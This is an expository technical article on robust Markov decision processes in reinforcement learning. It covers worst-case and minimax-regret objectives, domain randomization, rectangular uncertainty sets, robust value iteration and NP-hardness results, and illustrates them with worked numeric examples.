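# Robust MDPs, Worst-Case Objectives and Minimax Regret in Reinforcement Learning

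## Average return and what it can hide

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn a numerical reward. For example, a program that steers a robot might be rewarded for the distance the robot covers. Engineers normally train such an agent to earn as much as possible on average. The average is easy to estimate and improve, but an agent with a high average can still fail completely in some of the conditions it will meet. Researchers in control theory, operations research and machine learning have therefore developed other objectives. Some aim for the best result under the worst conditions, some limit the largest avoidable loss, and some put extra weight on bad outcomes. All of them modify the same basic model of an agent that acts over time.

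### The Markov decision process

That model is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It has a set of states, a set of actions, and a transition probability P(s′ | s, a) of reaching state s′ after action a in state s. Each step gives a reward r(s, a, s′). "Markov" means that the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and action. A discount factor γ, with 0 ≤ γ < 1, reduces the weight of later rewards by multiplying a reward t steps ahead by γᵗ. The return of a run is the sum of its discounted rewards. Since the transitions are random, so is the return, and the usual objective is its expected value.

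A policy, written π, is a rule for choosing actions. In principle the choice may depend on everything the agent has seen so far, but the simplest policies assign one fixed action to each state. The value function v(s) of a policy is the expected return from state s onward. Values obey a recursive relation, the Bellman equation: the value of a state equals the expected reward of the next step plus the discounted value of wherever that step leads. For the best possible policy it reads

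v(s) = max over a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) · (r(s, a, s′) + γ v(s′)),

where the sum runs over next states s′.

In the lecture notes *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, Grand-Clément (2026) proves that this equation has exactly one solution when there are finitely many states and actions. Taking a maximizing action in every state then gives a policy that is optimal from every starting state and needs no memory or randomness. The proof also gives an algorithm, which starts from any guess for v and repeatedly replaces it with the value of the right-hand side. This converges to the true values because each step multiplies the largest gap between any two guesses by at most γ.

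A small example from the same notes shows how much a policy's value depends on P. The agent has two actions in the start state. The first leads to a good state with probability p and to a bad state otherwise, and the second has these probabilities swapped. The good state gives a reward of 1, the bad state gives 0, and both lead back to the start. With p = 0.8 and γ = 0.9, always taking the first action is worth 3.79 from the start state, and always taking the second is worth 0.95. If the real p is 0.2, the two values are swapped, and an agent that always takes the first action gets a quarter of the return it could have had. The Bellman equation doesn't account for this kind of error, because P enters it as a known quantity.

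### Averaging over environments

Representing this kind of uncertainty requires a family of MDPs, each specified by an environment parameter θ, such as a friction value, a maze layout or a set of masses. In *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021) call θ the context and require it to stay constant within an episode (one run from start to finish). Their standard example is Procgen, a suite of video games with computer-generated levels, where θ is the random seed that determines the level. Researchers usually train an agent on 200 seeds and test it on the full range. In medicine, θ could be the patient, since patients respond differently to the same treatment.

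Write J(π, θ) for the expected return of policy π in environment θ, and p(θ) for the probability of meeting that environment. The average-case objective is then to maximize

Σ p(θ) J(π, θ)

over policies, with the sum running over environments. It contains two averages, one inside the other. J already averages over luck within an environment, such as a wheel that happens to slip. The outer sum averages over which environment the agent is in. The worst-case and regret objectives replace only the outer average.

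Domain randomization is the usual way to pursue this objective in deep reinforcement learning, where a neural network represents the policy. The simulator draws θ from a fixed distribution p(θ) at the start of each episode and keeps it until the episode ends. The learning algorithm then adjusts the policy toward actions that brought higher returns. Over many episodes, these adjustments improve the average return across p(θ) without anyone having to compute the sum. *Sim-to-Real Powertrain Vibration Control via Model-Based Assisted Domain-Randomized Reinforcement Learning* (Yonezawa, Yonezawa and Kajiwara, 2026) uses this formulation to train a controller that damps vibration in a car's powertrain.

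The method grew out of robotics, where training on real hardware is slow and breaks things. *What Transfers in Robot Learning?* (He and Xu, 2026) traces the visual version to work by Tobin and colleagues in 2017. Their object detector, trained only on synthetic images with random textures, lighting and camera positions, located real objects to within about 1.5 centimetres. A year later, Peng and colleagues randomized mass, friction, damping and latency in simulation, and the resulting policy pushed objects on a real robot with no further training. However, another group working with a four-legged robot found that randomizing the dynamics was not enough until they improved the simulator's model of the motors.

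Domain randomization is still routine for humanoid robots. *Scaling Behavior Foundation Model for Humanoid Robots* (2026) lists static friction drawn uniformly between 0.3 and 1.6, random mass added to the hands, and pushes lasting one to three seconds. *HuMBLE* (2026) randomizes joint friction for one robot, the Atlas R1, because its ankle linkage tends to stick.

According to He and Xu, designers still choose these ranges largely by trial and error, although some methods tune the distribution until simulated runs match real ones. *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations* (2020) notes that designers commonly sample uniformly within a range. So the p(θ) in the objective is often chosen for convenience and may have little to do with how frequently each environment occurs.

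### Three policies, three environments

Suppose a robot has to carry a parcel across a yard. The ground may be normal or slippery, or the task may be hopeless because the far gate is locked. The robot must choose one of three policies without knowing which of these environments it is in. Fast crosses at full speed, Careful crosses slowly, and Wait stays put for a small, certain reward. Regret, in the last column, is the best return available in an environment minus the policy's return there.

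| | Normal | Slippery | Hopeless | Average return | Lowest return | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.90 | 0.08 | 0.02 | | | |
| Fast | 10 | 0 | 0 | 9.00 | 0 | 6 |
| Careful | 7 | 6 | 0 | 6.78 | 0 | 3 |
| Wait | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 1 | 9 |

Fast has the highest average return, 0.90 × 10 = 9.0, against 0.90 × 7 + 0.08 × 6 = 6.78 for Careful and 1 for Wait. Wait has the highest minimum return, because it is the only policy that never earns zero. A policy's regret in each column is the gap between its return and the best return in that column. The best returns are 10, 6 and 1, so the regrets are 0, 6 and 1 for Fast; 3, 0 and 1 for Careful; and 9, 5 and 0 for Wait. Careful has the smallest maximum regret, so it is the minimax-regret choice.

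A policy that earns 9 every time has an average return of 9.0, and so does one that, like Fast, earns 10 nine times out of ten and nothing otherwise. The distribution doesn't have to be extreme to favour Fast. If the probability of the hopeless case stays at 0.02, Fast has the best average until the probability of slippery ground reaches almost a third. *Feasible Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning for Underspecified Environments* (2022) calls this unacceptable where safety or regulation requires good performance in environments that carry little weight in the average.

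One remedy is to weight the three environments equally, as in uniform domain randomization. The averages then become 3.33 for Fast, 4.33 for Careful and 1 for Wait. Careful now has the highest average, but it earns 3 points less than Fast on normal ground, where the robot spends nine tenths of its time. Yonezawa and colleagues report that, in practice, randomizing over wide ranges tends to produce overly conservative policies and makes training less stable. Optimizing an average can therefore also lead to excess caution if unlikely environments get too much weight.

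However, reweighting the environments does not always work. In *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020) construct a case with five environments and six policies. One policy earns 75 in every environment. Each of the other five earns 0 in a different environment and 100 in the remaining four. Under any distribution over the environments, at least one has a probability of 0.2 or less, and the policy that fails there averages at least 80. No distribution therefore makes the policy that earns 75 the best on average, though both the worst-case rule and minimax regret select it.

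Another remedy is to let the agent observe θ. A robot that recognized the ground could run on normal ground, walk on slippery ground and wait at a locked gate. It would earn 10, 6 and 1, the best return in every column, so all three rules would choose it. Its average would be 9.5, but using Fast everywhere averages 9.0. Training rarely reaches the exact optimum, so a learning process that stops within half a point of the best average could stop at Fast.

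*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) proves this formally for an agent that learns the wrong goal because it coincided with the right one during training. In the paper's example, a mouse searches mazes for cheese that is nearly always in the top-left corner, so going to the corner earns almost as much as going to the cheese. If returns lie between 0 and 1 and the cheese is outside the corner in a fraction α of the training mazes, a corner-seeking mouse's average return is at most α below the best possible. If training accepts any policy whose average return is within ε of the best, corner-seeking therefore qualifies whenever α is no larger than ε. If the mouse is then moved to a set of mazes where the cheese is outside the corner in a fraction β of cases, and it loses more than C in each of those cases, its average return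 falls short of the best by more than βC, which can be large.

The theorem shows that training on average return can produce such a policy. How often this happens depends on which policies neural networks tend to find, which the proof does not cover.

### The three rules and their inputs

Let B(θ) stand for the best return that any policy achieves in environment θ, so that the regret of π there is B(θ) − J(π, θ). The three rules are then:

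| Rule | Formula | Choice in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Average case | max over π of Σ p(θ) J(π, θ) | Fast |
| Worst case | max over π of min over θ of J(π, θ) | Wait |
| Minimax regret | min over π of max over θ of (B(θ) − J(π, θ)) | Careful |

The worst-case rule, or maximin, comes from Abraham Wald, the statistician whose work in 1939 and 1950 founded statistical decision theory (Manski 2026, *Systemic Methodological Dysfunction in Statistical Research for Clinical Decisions*). Leonard Savage proposed minimax regret in 1951.

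To apply the average-case rule, a designer needs a distribution over environments. In *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, Manski (2026) treats averaging as suitable for decision makers who find some distribution credible, and the other two rules as suitable for those who do not. The yard example specified the probabilities, but for a robot about to enter a building no robot has entered before, someone has to make them up.

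The worst-case rule needs only the set of environments, not their probabilities, but its result depends heavily on which environments are in the set. Removing the hopeless environment, which has a probability of 0.02, changes the lowest returns to 0 for Fast, 6 for Careful and 1 for Wait, so the choice moves from Wait to Careful.

Minimax regret requires the uncertainty set and B(θ), the best achievable return, for every θ in it. In a table with three columns, one for each θ, B(θ) is the largest entry in each column. For a robot whose friction and mass vary over continuous ranges, finding B(θ) exactly means solving a separate MDP for each of infinitely many values of θ.

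## Worst-case return over a set of possible dynamics

A robust MDP applies the worst-case rule to transition probabilities. Its states, actions, rewards and discount factor are those of an ordinary MDP, but a whole set 𝒫 of transition models, the uncertainty set, takes the place of the single model P. Write R(π, P) for the expected return of policy π under model P. The robust MDP problem is then to find

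max over π of min over P in 𝒫 of R(π, P).

Mathematicians write "sup" and "inf" here instead of "max" and "min" because an infinite set may not have a largest or smallest member. The resulting number is called the robust value. In the yard example, 𝒫 has three members, one for each column of the table. The robust value is 1, which the robot gets by waiting.

The formula describes a game in which the agent commits to a policy, an adversary sees that policy and picks the worst model for it, and then the run begins. If the policy is randomized, the adversary knows the probability of each action but not which action will be drawn. Moving first never helps the agent, because an agent that saw the model before choosing a policy could always do at least as well.

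### From 1973 to 2005

Satia and Lave did the earliest work on this problem in *Markovian Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Probabilities* (1973). They considered an agent that assumes the worst model, one that assumes the best, and a Bayesian one that averages over models. They used the worst-case and best-case solutions to bound the Bayesian return from below and above. In *Markov Decision Processes with Imprecise Transition Probabilities* (1994), White and Eldeib described the possible transition probabilities with linear inequalities, which can express a statistical confidence limit or a verbal statement such as "more likely than not".

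*Sequential Decision-Making under Uncertainty* (Ou and Bi, 2024) reports that sets of this kind required heavy computation, could represent statistical error badly, and could lead to excessively cautious policies. Iyengar's *Robust dynamic programming* (2002) and Nilim and El Ghaoui's *Robustness in Markov Decision Problems with Uncertain Transition Matrices* then independently gave the subject its modern form. Both built the uncertainty set from confidence regions around an estimated model and took a minimum over that set inside the Bellman equation, which added little computation. The journal versions appeared in 2005, Nilim and El Ghaoui's under the title *Robust control of Markov decision processes with uncertain transition matrices*.

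These methods work for rectangular sets, in which the adversary's choice in one state does not restrict its choice in another. For arbitrary sets, most of the properties that make an ordinary MDP easy to solve no longer hold.

### Learning which model is real

In an ordinary MDP, an agent gains nothing from remembering the past. Grand-Clément shows that memory can help in a robust MDP, using the earlier example in which the first action reaches the good state with probability p and the second with probability 1 − p. Suppose the designer knows only that p is either 0 or 1. Then one action always reaches the good state and the other never does, but the agent doesn't know which.

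An agent that always takes the same action has a worst-case return of 0, because the adversary picks the model in which that action fails. A stationary policy uses the same action probabilities at every visit to a state. The best one here chooses its action by a fair coin toss, so it reaches the good state half the time under either model. At γ = 0.9, reaching the good state every time would give a return of γ/(1 − γ²) = 4.74, so the coin-toss policy guarantees an expected return of 2.37.

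An agent with memory needs to flip the coin only for its first choice. If that action leads to the good state, the agent repeats it forever. Otherwise, it switches permanently to the other action. It earns an average reward of 1/2 from the first choice and a reward of 1 from every later choice, so its expected return is γ(1/2 + γ²/(1 − γ²)) = 4.29 under both models. No policy can guarantee more, since the agent has no information when it makes the first choice.

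This advantage depends on which models are in the set. If p can take any value from 0 to 1, the adversary can choose p = 1/2. Both actions are then equally good, so observing the outcomes doesn't help, and no policy earns more than 2.37. Adding intermediate models to a set can therefore lower the robust value, even though none of them is the worst case for an agent that always repeats one action.

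### Why arbitrary sets are hard

An ordinary MDP has a policy that is optimal from every starting state, and therefore from any random mixture of them, but a robust MDP may not. In a slightly simplified version of Grand-Clément's example, the run starts in state A or state B and ends after one step. The expected rewards in both states depend on the same unknown number p, which is between 0 and 1. In A, the best action has an expected reward of 1 − p. In B, the agent can take a safe action worth 0 or a gamble with an expected reward of 2p − 1.

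An agent that is certain to start in B should play safe, because the gamble loses 1 if p is 0. If a fair coin decides the starting state instead, the adversary must choose one p for both states, and lowering p makes the gamble worse but raises the reward in A. An agent that gambles half the time in B then guarantees an expected return of 1/4, while one that always plays safe guarantees 0. When the agent always starts in B, however, gambling half the time guarantees only −1/2. The best action in B therefore depends on how likely the agent was to start in A, so a designer can't work out the policy one state at a time.

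Finding the worst case can be NP-hard even for a fixed policy, so a fast general method for it would also give fast methods for every problem whose solutions are easy to check. Ou and Bi credit the first hardness proofs for robust MDPs to Bagnell and colleagues in 2001 and to Wiesemann and colleagues in 2013. Grand-Clément adapts a later proof by Goh and coauthors that uses the Hamiltonian cycle problem. That problem is to decide whether a network of points and one-way links has a round trip that visits every point exactly once.

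The proof turns each of the network's n points into a state. The agent has only one action, and it earns 1 whenever it is at the starting point and 0 elsewhere. The adversary can choose any transition probabilities that use only existing links, as long as the probabilities leading into each point also add up to 1. It can lower the return by keeping the agent away from the starting point, but this condition limits the average time between visits to at most n steps. For a given average, discounting makes the return lowest when every trip back takes the same time. The return therefore cannot fall below 1/(1 − γⁿ), and it reaches this bound only if the agent comes back after exactly n steps every time.

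The adversary can achieve this only by sending the agent through all n points without repeating any, so the worst-case return equals 1/(1 − γⁿ) exactly when the network has a Hamiltonian cycle. With four points and γ = 0.9, a full tour gives a return of 2.91. If the links only connect the points in two separate pairs, the agent is back at the start every second step and the worst-case return is 5.26. A fast algorithm for computing worst-case returns could therefore also be used to detect Hamiltonian cycles quickly.

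Finding the policy with the best worst-case return is NP-hard in general, even with only two models in the set. Evaluating a stationary policy is easy in that case, by computing its return under each model and taking the lower one. According to Grand-Clément, maximizing the equally weighted average of the two returns is also NP-hard. The difficulty comes from having to do well under several models with one policy.

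### Fixed and changing dynamics

So far the adversary has chosen one model before the run and kept it. Nilim and El Ghaoui call this stationary uncertainty and contrast it with time-varying uncertainty, where the adversary can pick a new model from the set at every step. Iyengar calls the two adversaries static and dynamic.

The difference is large in the example where p is 0 or 1. The table gives the guaranteed returns at γ = 0.9 against an adversary that must choose p before seeing the agent's next action.

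| Policy | p fixed for the whole run | p may change at every visit |
|---|---|---|
| Always the first action | 0 | 0 |
| Fair coin at every visit | 2.37 | 2.37 |
| Fair coin once, then the action that worked | 4.29 | 0.45 |

If p can change between visits, the agent can't use what it learned on the first visit to predict what will happen on the next. Worse, an agent that has settled on one action is predictable, so the adversary can make that action fail from then on. Grand-Clément shows that choosing the action by coin toss on every visit is optimal in this case.

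The worst-case return also depends on whether the adversary sees the agent's action before choosing the dynamics. *Robust Markov Decision Processes: A Place Where AI and Formal Methods Meet* (Suilen, Badings and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which two actions each lead to a reward of 50 or 100, and one unknown number shifts their odds in opposite directions. The agent can guarantee an expected reward of 75 if the adversary must choose that number before seeing the action, but only 55 if the adversary sees the action first.

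Fixed dynamics describe a robot with an unknown but constant mass, a patient whose response to a drug does not change during treatment, or any other stable process estimated from limited data. Changing dynamics describe weather or traffic. Iyengar compares routing on roads with routing in a data network. By the time a driver returns to the same junction, traffic may well have changed, so it is reasonable to let the adversary choose again at each visit. Data packets move so fast that delays may stay nearly constant between visits.

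The wrong kind of adversary can produce dynamics that are impossible in reality. Iyengar illustrates this with an urn that holds 30 red balls and 60 that are blue or green in unknown proportion. Someone draws a ball, first announces whether it is green, and later reveals its colour. The chance of red is 1/3 whatever the proportion. But if the adversary can choose the proportion separately for each stage, it can first make all 60 balls green, so that the chance of drawing a ball that isn't green is only 1/3. It can then make all 60 blue, so that a ball that isn't green has only a 1/3 chance of being red. The overall chance of red falls to 1/9, which is impossible for any urn of this kind.

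Even for an agent that never learns, the two adversaries can produce very different returns. Grand-Clément describes a process with two states, one action, and a reward of 1 for each step on which the state stays the same. One model sends the agent to the first state from either state, another sends it to the second, and the set also contains all mixtures of the two. An adversary that alternates between the two models moves the agent at every step and holds the return to 0. Under the worst fixed mixture, the return is about 4.99 at γ = 0.9.

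For rectangular sets, Iyengar proves that a stationary policy has the same worst-case return whether the adversary fixes the dynamics once or can change them at every visit to a state. The returns are equal because an adversary that can change the dynamics still does best by making the same choice at every visit.

Nilim and El Ghaoui use both models of uncertainty. They assume fixed dynamics when they build the uncertainty set, because confidence regions are much easier to derive for a process that doesn't change. They then compute the policy against changing dynamics, because a recursion can solve that problem. The resulting guarantee also covers fixed dynamics, since an adversary that can change the model can also keep it fixed.

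### What the guarantee covers

Let π* be a policy that attains the robust value z. If the true model P⁰ is in 𝒫, then

R(π*, P⁰) ≥ z.

This follows from the definition, since z is the lowest return of π* over the set and P⁰ is in the set. The inequality holds for any set, rectangular or not, although z may be hard to compute. If the dynamics can change during the run, the guarantee holds only if the designer computed z against an adversary that can change them. In the example above, an agent that relies on the fixed-dynamics guarantee of 4.29 could end up with 0.45.

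When the set is estimated from data, the guarantee holds only with some probability. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem, 2013) uses past observations to build a set that contains the unknown parameters with probability 1 − β. The policy computed for this set then achieves at least its worst-case value with confidence at least 1 − β. If β = 0.05 and many designers each collected their own data and followed the procedure, at least 95% of them would get a valid lower bound. This does not mean that 95% of an agent's runs will reach that bound.

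The guarantee doesn't cover individual runs, because R is an expected return. A policy with a guaranteed value of 5 may earn 10 on half its runs and nothing on the rest. The guarantee also doesn't cover models outside the set. If the designer of the yard robot never considered a flooded yard, a robust value of 1 gives no information about what happens when the yard floods.

A robust policy can also fall far short of what was possible, as waiting does for the yard robot on normal ground.

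Finally, several policies can have the same worst-case return but perform differently under other models. In another two-model example from Grand-Clément, one policy returns 1 under both models, while another returns 1 under the first and 2 under the second. The worst-case rule ranks them equally. A designer can break such ties by choosing, among the policies that attain the robust value, the one with the highest total return across the models. Grand-Clément proves that no other policy can improve on this one under one model without doing worse under another.

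## Rectangularity: computing the worst case state by state

In a rectangular set, the adversary's choice in one state doesn't restrict its choices in other states, so a designer can find the worst case one state at a time, using nearly the same recursion as for an ordinary MDP.

### Two kinds of rectangularity

A transition model consists of one probability distribution over next states for each state and action. In a state-action rectangular uncertainty set, each pair (s, a) has its own set 𝒫(s, a) of possible distributions, and the choice for one pair doesn't restrict the choice for any other. The uncertainty set is therefore the Cartesian product of the sets 𝒫(s, a). It is called rectangular because a rectangle is the Cartesian product of two intervals.

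A state-rectangular set is a product of sets 𝒫(s), one for each state. Each member of 𝒫(s) specifies the distributions for all actions in state s. The adversary still chooses independently in different states, but its choice for one action can restrict its choice for another action in the same state. Every state-action rectangular set is also state-rectangular.

Grand-Clément gives a simple test for state-rectangularity. Any two models in the set can be combined into a new one by copying, in each state, the transitions of one or the other. The set is state-rectangular if and only if every model built this way also belongs to it.

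Suppose the yard from the first section has ten squares, and the ground is either normal everywhere or slippery everywhere. This set of two models is not rectangular, because it contains no yard that is slippery in some squares and normal in others. Its rectangular extension, the smallest rectangular set that contains both models, has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 models, one for each pattern of slippery squares. A guarantee for the larger set also holds for the smaller one, but the robot then guards against 1,022 mixed yards, which the original set rules out. This is one way rectangularity causes excess caution.

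The uncertainty set in the earlier example with a good and a bad state is state-rectangular, since only the start state has uncertain transitions and no uncertainty is shared between states. However, the same number p determines the transition probabilities for both actions, so the set is not state-action rectangular.

### The robust Bellman equation

For a state-action rectangular set, the robust Bellman equation is

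v(s) = max over a of min over p in 𝒫(s, a) of Σ p(s′) · (r(s, a, s′) + γ v(s′)).

The robust Bellman equation differs from the ordinary one only in the minimum. The agent picks the action, and the adversary picks the worst transition distribution that the uncertainty set allows for that action.

In an example update for one action, the three possible next states have values 10, 5 and 0 and nominal probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, so the expected next value is 7.5. The uncertainty set contains every distribution within an L1 distance of 0.2 from the nominal one, so the absolute changes in the three probabilities can add up to at most 0.2. Moving 0.1 of probability from one state to another reaches this limit, because one probability falls by 0.1 and another rises by 0.1.

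The loss from such a move is 0.1 times the difference between the two values, so the adversary moves probability from the best state to the worst. The probabilities become 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the expected next value falls to 6.5. With a reward of 1 and a discount factor of 0.9, the action's updated value (its backup) falls from 1 + 0.9 × 7.5 = 7.75 to 1 + 0.9 × 6.5 = 6.85.

This can change the agent's choice. Suppose another action also earns 1 and always leads to a state worth 7. Its backup is 7.3, so an agent that plans with the nominal model prefers the first action and a robust agent prefers the second.

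The equation has exactly one solution because, as in an ordinary MDP, its update is a contraction. Suppose two guesses for v differ by at most d in every state. Under any single model, their backups differ by at most γd, because a backup contains a weighted average of next values multiplied by γ. Taking the lowest backup over models and then the highest over actions cannot increase this difference. Each update therefore multiplies the largest gap between two guesses by at most γ.

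Rectangularity makes the solution equal to the robust value, though the argument above doesn't use it. If the agent's policy is fixed, the adversary faces an ordinary MDP. It has the same states, its action in state s is a choice from 𝒫(s), and its rewards are the agent's with the sign reversed. In a rectangular set, any combination of these choices is a permitted model. An ordinary MDP always has a policy that is optimal from every starting state, so one model in the set is the worst for the agent from every starting state.

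Robust value iteration uses the equation as an algorithm:

1. Start with any guess for v, such as 0 in every state.
2. For each state and action, find the distribution in 𝒫(s, a) with the lowest backup.
3. Set the new v(s) to the highest of these backups over the actions.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until no value changes by more than ε(1 − γ).
5. In each state, choose the action that gave the maximum in the last update.

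The values are then within ε of the robust values, and the policy's worst-case return is within 2εγ/(1 − γ) of the best possible, which is 0.18 for ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.9. Grand-Clément also bounds the number of updates. With the same ε, if the first update changes no value by more than 1, the algorithm needs at most 70 updates at γ = 0.9 and 922 at γ = 0.99.

Each update requires a small optimization for every state and action. For an L1 set, the algorithm only has to sort the next states by value and move probability from the highest-valued to the lowest-valued. Iyengar gave methods for several other distances, as did Nilim and El Ghaoui.

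Robust policy iteration instead computes the full worst-case value of the current policy before improving it. Its error also shrinks by at least the factor γ in each round, but each round requires solving the adversary's whole MDP. Linear programming, a third standard method for ordinary MDPs, works poorly for robust ones. Grand-Clément gives a linear program for state-action rectangular sets with flat faces, but it needs a separate group of variables for every deterministic policy, and there are 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 of these with only ten states and four actions.

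### When the best policy has to randomize

With a state-action rectangular set, the agent never needs to randomize. The adversary's worst distribution for one action doesn't depend on how often the agent takes the others, so each action has a fixed worst-case backup. The value of a randomized choice is a weighted average of these backups, which cannot exceed the largest.

In a state-rectangular set, the adversary may have to divide its effort between actions. Suppose that the first action in the worked example has a twin, with the same reward, next states and nominal probabilities. The designer could give each action its own L1 allowance of 0.2, or a single allowance of 0.2 for both deviations added together. These are the worst-case backups:

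| Agent's choice | Separate allowances | Shared allowance |
|---|---|---|
| Always the same action | 6.85 | 6.85 |
| Fair coin between the twins | 6.85 | 7.30 |

If the agent always takes the same action, the adversary uses the whole shared allowance on that action. If the agent tosses a coin to choose between the twin actions, any change the adversary applies to one of them takes effect only half the time. The adversary can then lower the expected next value by only 0.5, to 7.0, which gives a backup of 1 + 0.9 × 7.0 = 7.30.

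The robust Bellman equation for state-rectangular sets therefore lets the agent choose a probability π(a | s) for each action:

v(s) = max over π of min over P in 𝒫(s) of Σ π(a | s) P(s′ | s, a) · (r(s, a, s′) + γ v(s′)),

where the sum runs over actions and next states. The agent may not have to mix many actions. According to Grand-Clément, it never needs more than one plus the dimension of 𝒫(s), so two actions are enough when a single unknown number determines the transitions from a state. Randomizing can still be awkward in practice. If the states are health conditions and the actions are treatments, a hospital would have to explain why it gives different treatments to patients in the same condition.

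Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem proved that a solution of this equation gives an optimal policy if the set is convex as well as state-rectangular. A set is convex if it contains every mixture of any two of its members. The set must also include its boundary, so that a worst model exists. Under these conditions, no policy with memory does better than the best stationary one.

The good-and-bad-state example shows why convexity matters. The set with every p from 0 to 1 is convex, while the set with only p = 0 and p = 1 is state-rectangular but not convex. The robust Bellman equation gives 2.37 for both sets, but a policy with memory can guarantee 4.29 for the second. The equation gives the same value because, for fixed action probabilities, the backup is linear in the model, so adding mixtures of models cannot lower its minimum. The equation therefore gives the best stationary policy for the non-convex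 set but misses the better policy with memory.

Convexity also means that it doesn't matter whether the agent or the adversary chooses first. In a convex state-rectangular set, there is a policy and a model such that neither side can gain by changing its choice alone. In the example, these are the coin toss and p = 1/2. The proof applies a minimax theorem to each backup, which is linear in the action probabilities and linear in the transition probabilities, and uses rectangularity to combine the results. The usual minimax theorems can't be applied directly to the return over a whole run, because they require it to be concave in the policy and convex in the model, and it is neither.

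State-action rectangular sets don't need to be convex. The adversary can pick the worst distribution for every action without knowing the agent's policy, and these choices form one model in the set. No policy, with or without memory, can achieve more than the robust value against this model.

### Faster updates for state-rectangular sets

Updates for state-rectangular sets take more computation because the algorithm must find the agent's action probabilities and the adversary's distributions together. Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem used commercial optimization software for each update, an approach that is practical mainly for small problems.

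*Efficient Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes with s-Rectangular Ambiguity Sets* (Ho, Petrik and Wiesemann, 2026) replaces this step with a series of simpler problems. The method applies to sets that limit the sum of the deviations over all actions, like the shared allowance above. For each action, the algorithm finds the smallest deviation from the nominal probabilities that lowers the backup to a given level. If these deviations add up to no more than the limit, the adversary can hold the agent to that level. The algorithm then searches for the lowest level the adversary can reach.

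In the example with twins, lowering both expected next values to 7.0 requires moving 0.05 of probability for each action. Each move is an L1 deviation of 0.1, so together they use the whole allowance of 0.2.

Ho and colleagues develop exact methods for sets based on the L1 and L2 distances, and approximate methods for two sets based on information-theoretic divergences. In their experiments, these methods were several orders of magnitude faster than leading commercial solvers. Solving the robust problem often took only a logarithmic factor longer than solving the ordinary MDP.

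Ho and colleagues point out that an earlier method by Derman and coauthors takes almost the same time as solving an ordinary MDP, but doesn't require the adversary's transition probabilities to be non-negative or to add up to 1. The resulting policies can be too conservative, and the method works only for small uncertainty sets. Grand-Clément and Petrik have found a convex formulation that might eventually lead to a proof that robust MDPs are solvable in polynomial time, but its coefficients are exponentially large, so it isn't yet useful for computation.

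### Why other sets do not work in general

Since many real uncertainties link states, researchers have looked for larger classes of sets that the same kind of recursion can handle. Grand-Clément, Si and Wang (2024) prove in *Dynamic Programming—Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes* that, among closed convex sets, only state-rectangular ones guarantee that the recursion gives the correct worst-case return of a stationary policy for all rewards, starting distributions and discount factors. If the recursion takes a separate minimum for each action, only state-action rectangular sets guarantee this.

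The proof depends on a condition called simultaneous solvability. The recursion finds a separate minimum in each state, and the result is the true worst case only if one model in the set attains all these minima at once. The earlier example with starting states A and B violates this condition, because the worst p is 1 in A and 0 for a gamble in B. For the policy that gambles half the time in B, the recursion gives 0 in A and −1/2 in B. When a fair coin decides the starting state, these values average −1/4, but the policy guarantees 1/4.

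If a set isn't rectangular, the recursion computes the worst case over the set's rectangular extension, so the answer can be too low but never too high.

As a minor exception, the recursion can work for a non-convex set that is not rectangular. Take a process with two states and one action, and let p and q be the probabilities of moving to the first state from the first and from the second. The set of four models in which p and q are each 0 or 1 is rectangular. Adding the model with p = q = 1/2 makes the set non-rectangular, because it then contains (0, 0) and (1/2, 1/2) but not (0, 1/2). The recursion still works because one of the original four models is always at least as bad as the added one.

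A second group of theorems concerns policies that are optimal from every starting state, a question Grand-Clément credits Benyamine and coauthors (2026) with studying. Suppose there are at least two states and two actions, and the uncertainty set is convex and closed. Then such a policy exists for every choice of rewards and discount factor if and only if the set is state-rectangular. The same holds even if the policy may use memory. If the policy must also be deterministic, the set has to be state-action rectangular.

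These theorems cover every possible reward function, so they don't rule out sets that work with a restricted class of rewards. They also don't rule out methods that give the agent more information than the current state.

### Tractable sets that link states

Factor sets, or r-rectangular sets, use the first of these openings. The transition probabilities have the form

P(s′ | s, a) = Σ u(i | s, a) wᵢ(s′),

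where the sum runs over r factors. Each factor wᵢ is an uncertain distribution over next states, and the adversary chooses it from its own set, independently of the others. The designer knows the weights u(i | s, a), which are non-negative and add up to 1. For a patient with an infection, one factor could be the distribution of next month's health if the infection clears, and the other the distribution if it does not. The known weights would be the chances of clearing it under each treatment. The same two factors then affect every state and action, so the set is generally not rectangular.

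If the reward depends only on the current state and action, this link doesn't restrict the adversary. The expected next value is an average of the sums Σ wᵢ(s′) v(s′) over the factors i, with non-negative weights, so minimizing every sum gives the worst case for all states and actions at once. The robust Bellman equation therefore holds, a deterministic stationary policy is optimal, and the worst-case return equals that of the state-action rectangular extension.

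We can also see this by adding an intermediate state for each factor. The process first moves to one of these states with the known probabilities u, and then to an ordinary state according to wᵢ. All the uncertainty is in the intermediate states, where it is state-action rectangular. Each original step becomes two, so the new discount factor is √γ.

The argument fails if rewards depend on the next state, because the adversary may then want to change the same factor in opposite directions for different actions. In an ordinary MDP, a designer can replace such rewards with their expected values, but in a robust MDP those values depend on the uncertain probabilities. Grand-Clément and colleagues note that papers on factor sets often rely on rewards not depending on the next state without stating this as an assumption.

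Grand-Clément gives an example with two states and a single factor. Whatever the agent does, it moves to the first state with an unknown probability p. The agent effectively bets on the next state. At γ = 0.9, the best stationary policy guarantees −3.33. A policy that uses the state it reaches after the first step as evidence about p guarantees −2.66.

Even evaluating a fixed policy is NP-hard in this case. The proof, which Grand-Clément credits ChatGPT with finding, uses the clique problem, which is to decide whether a network contains k points that are all directly linked to each other. The states are a starting state and the points of the network, and the adversary chooses one distribution from which every next point is drawn. The agent earns 1 whenever two successive points are not linked, which includes drawing the same point twice in a row. The adversary does best by spreading the probability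 evenly over the largest fully linked group. The agent then earns only on repeats, which have probability 1/k if the group has k points. With γ = 1/2, the worst-case return is 1/k, so computing it gives the size of the largest group.

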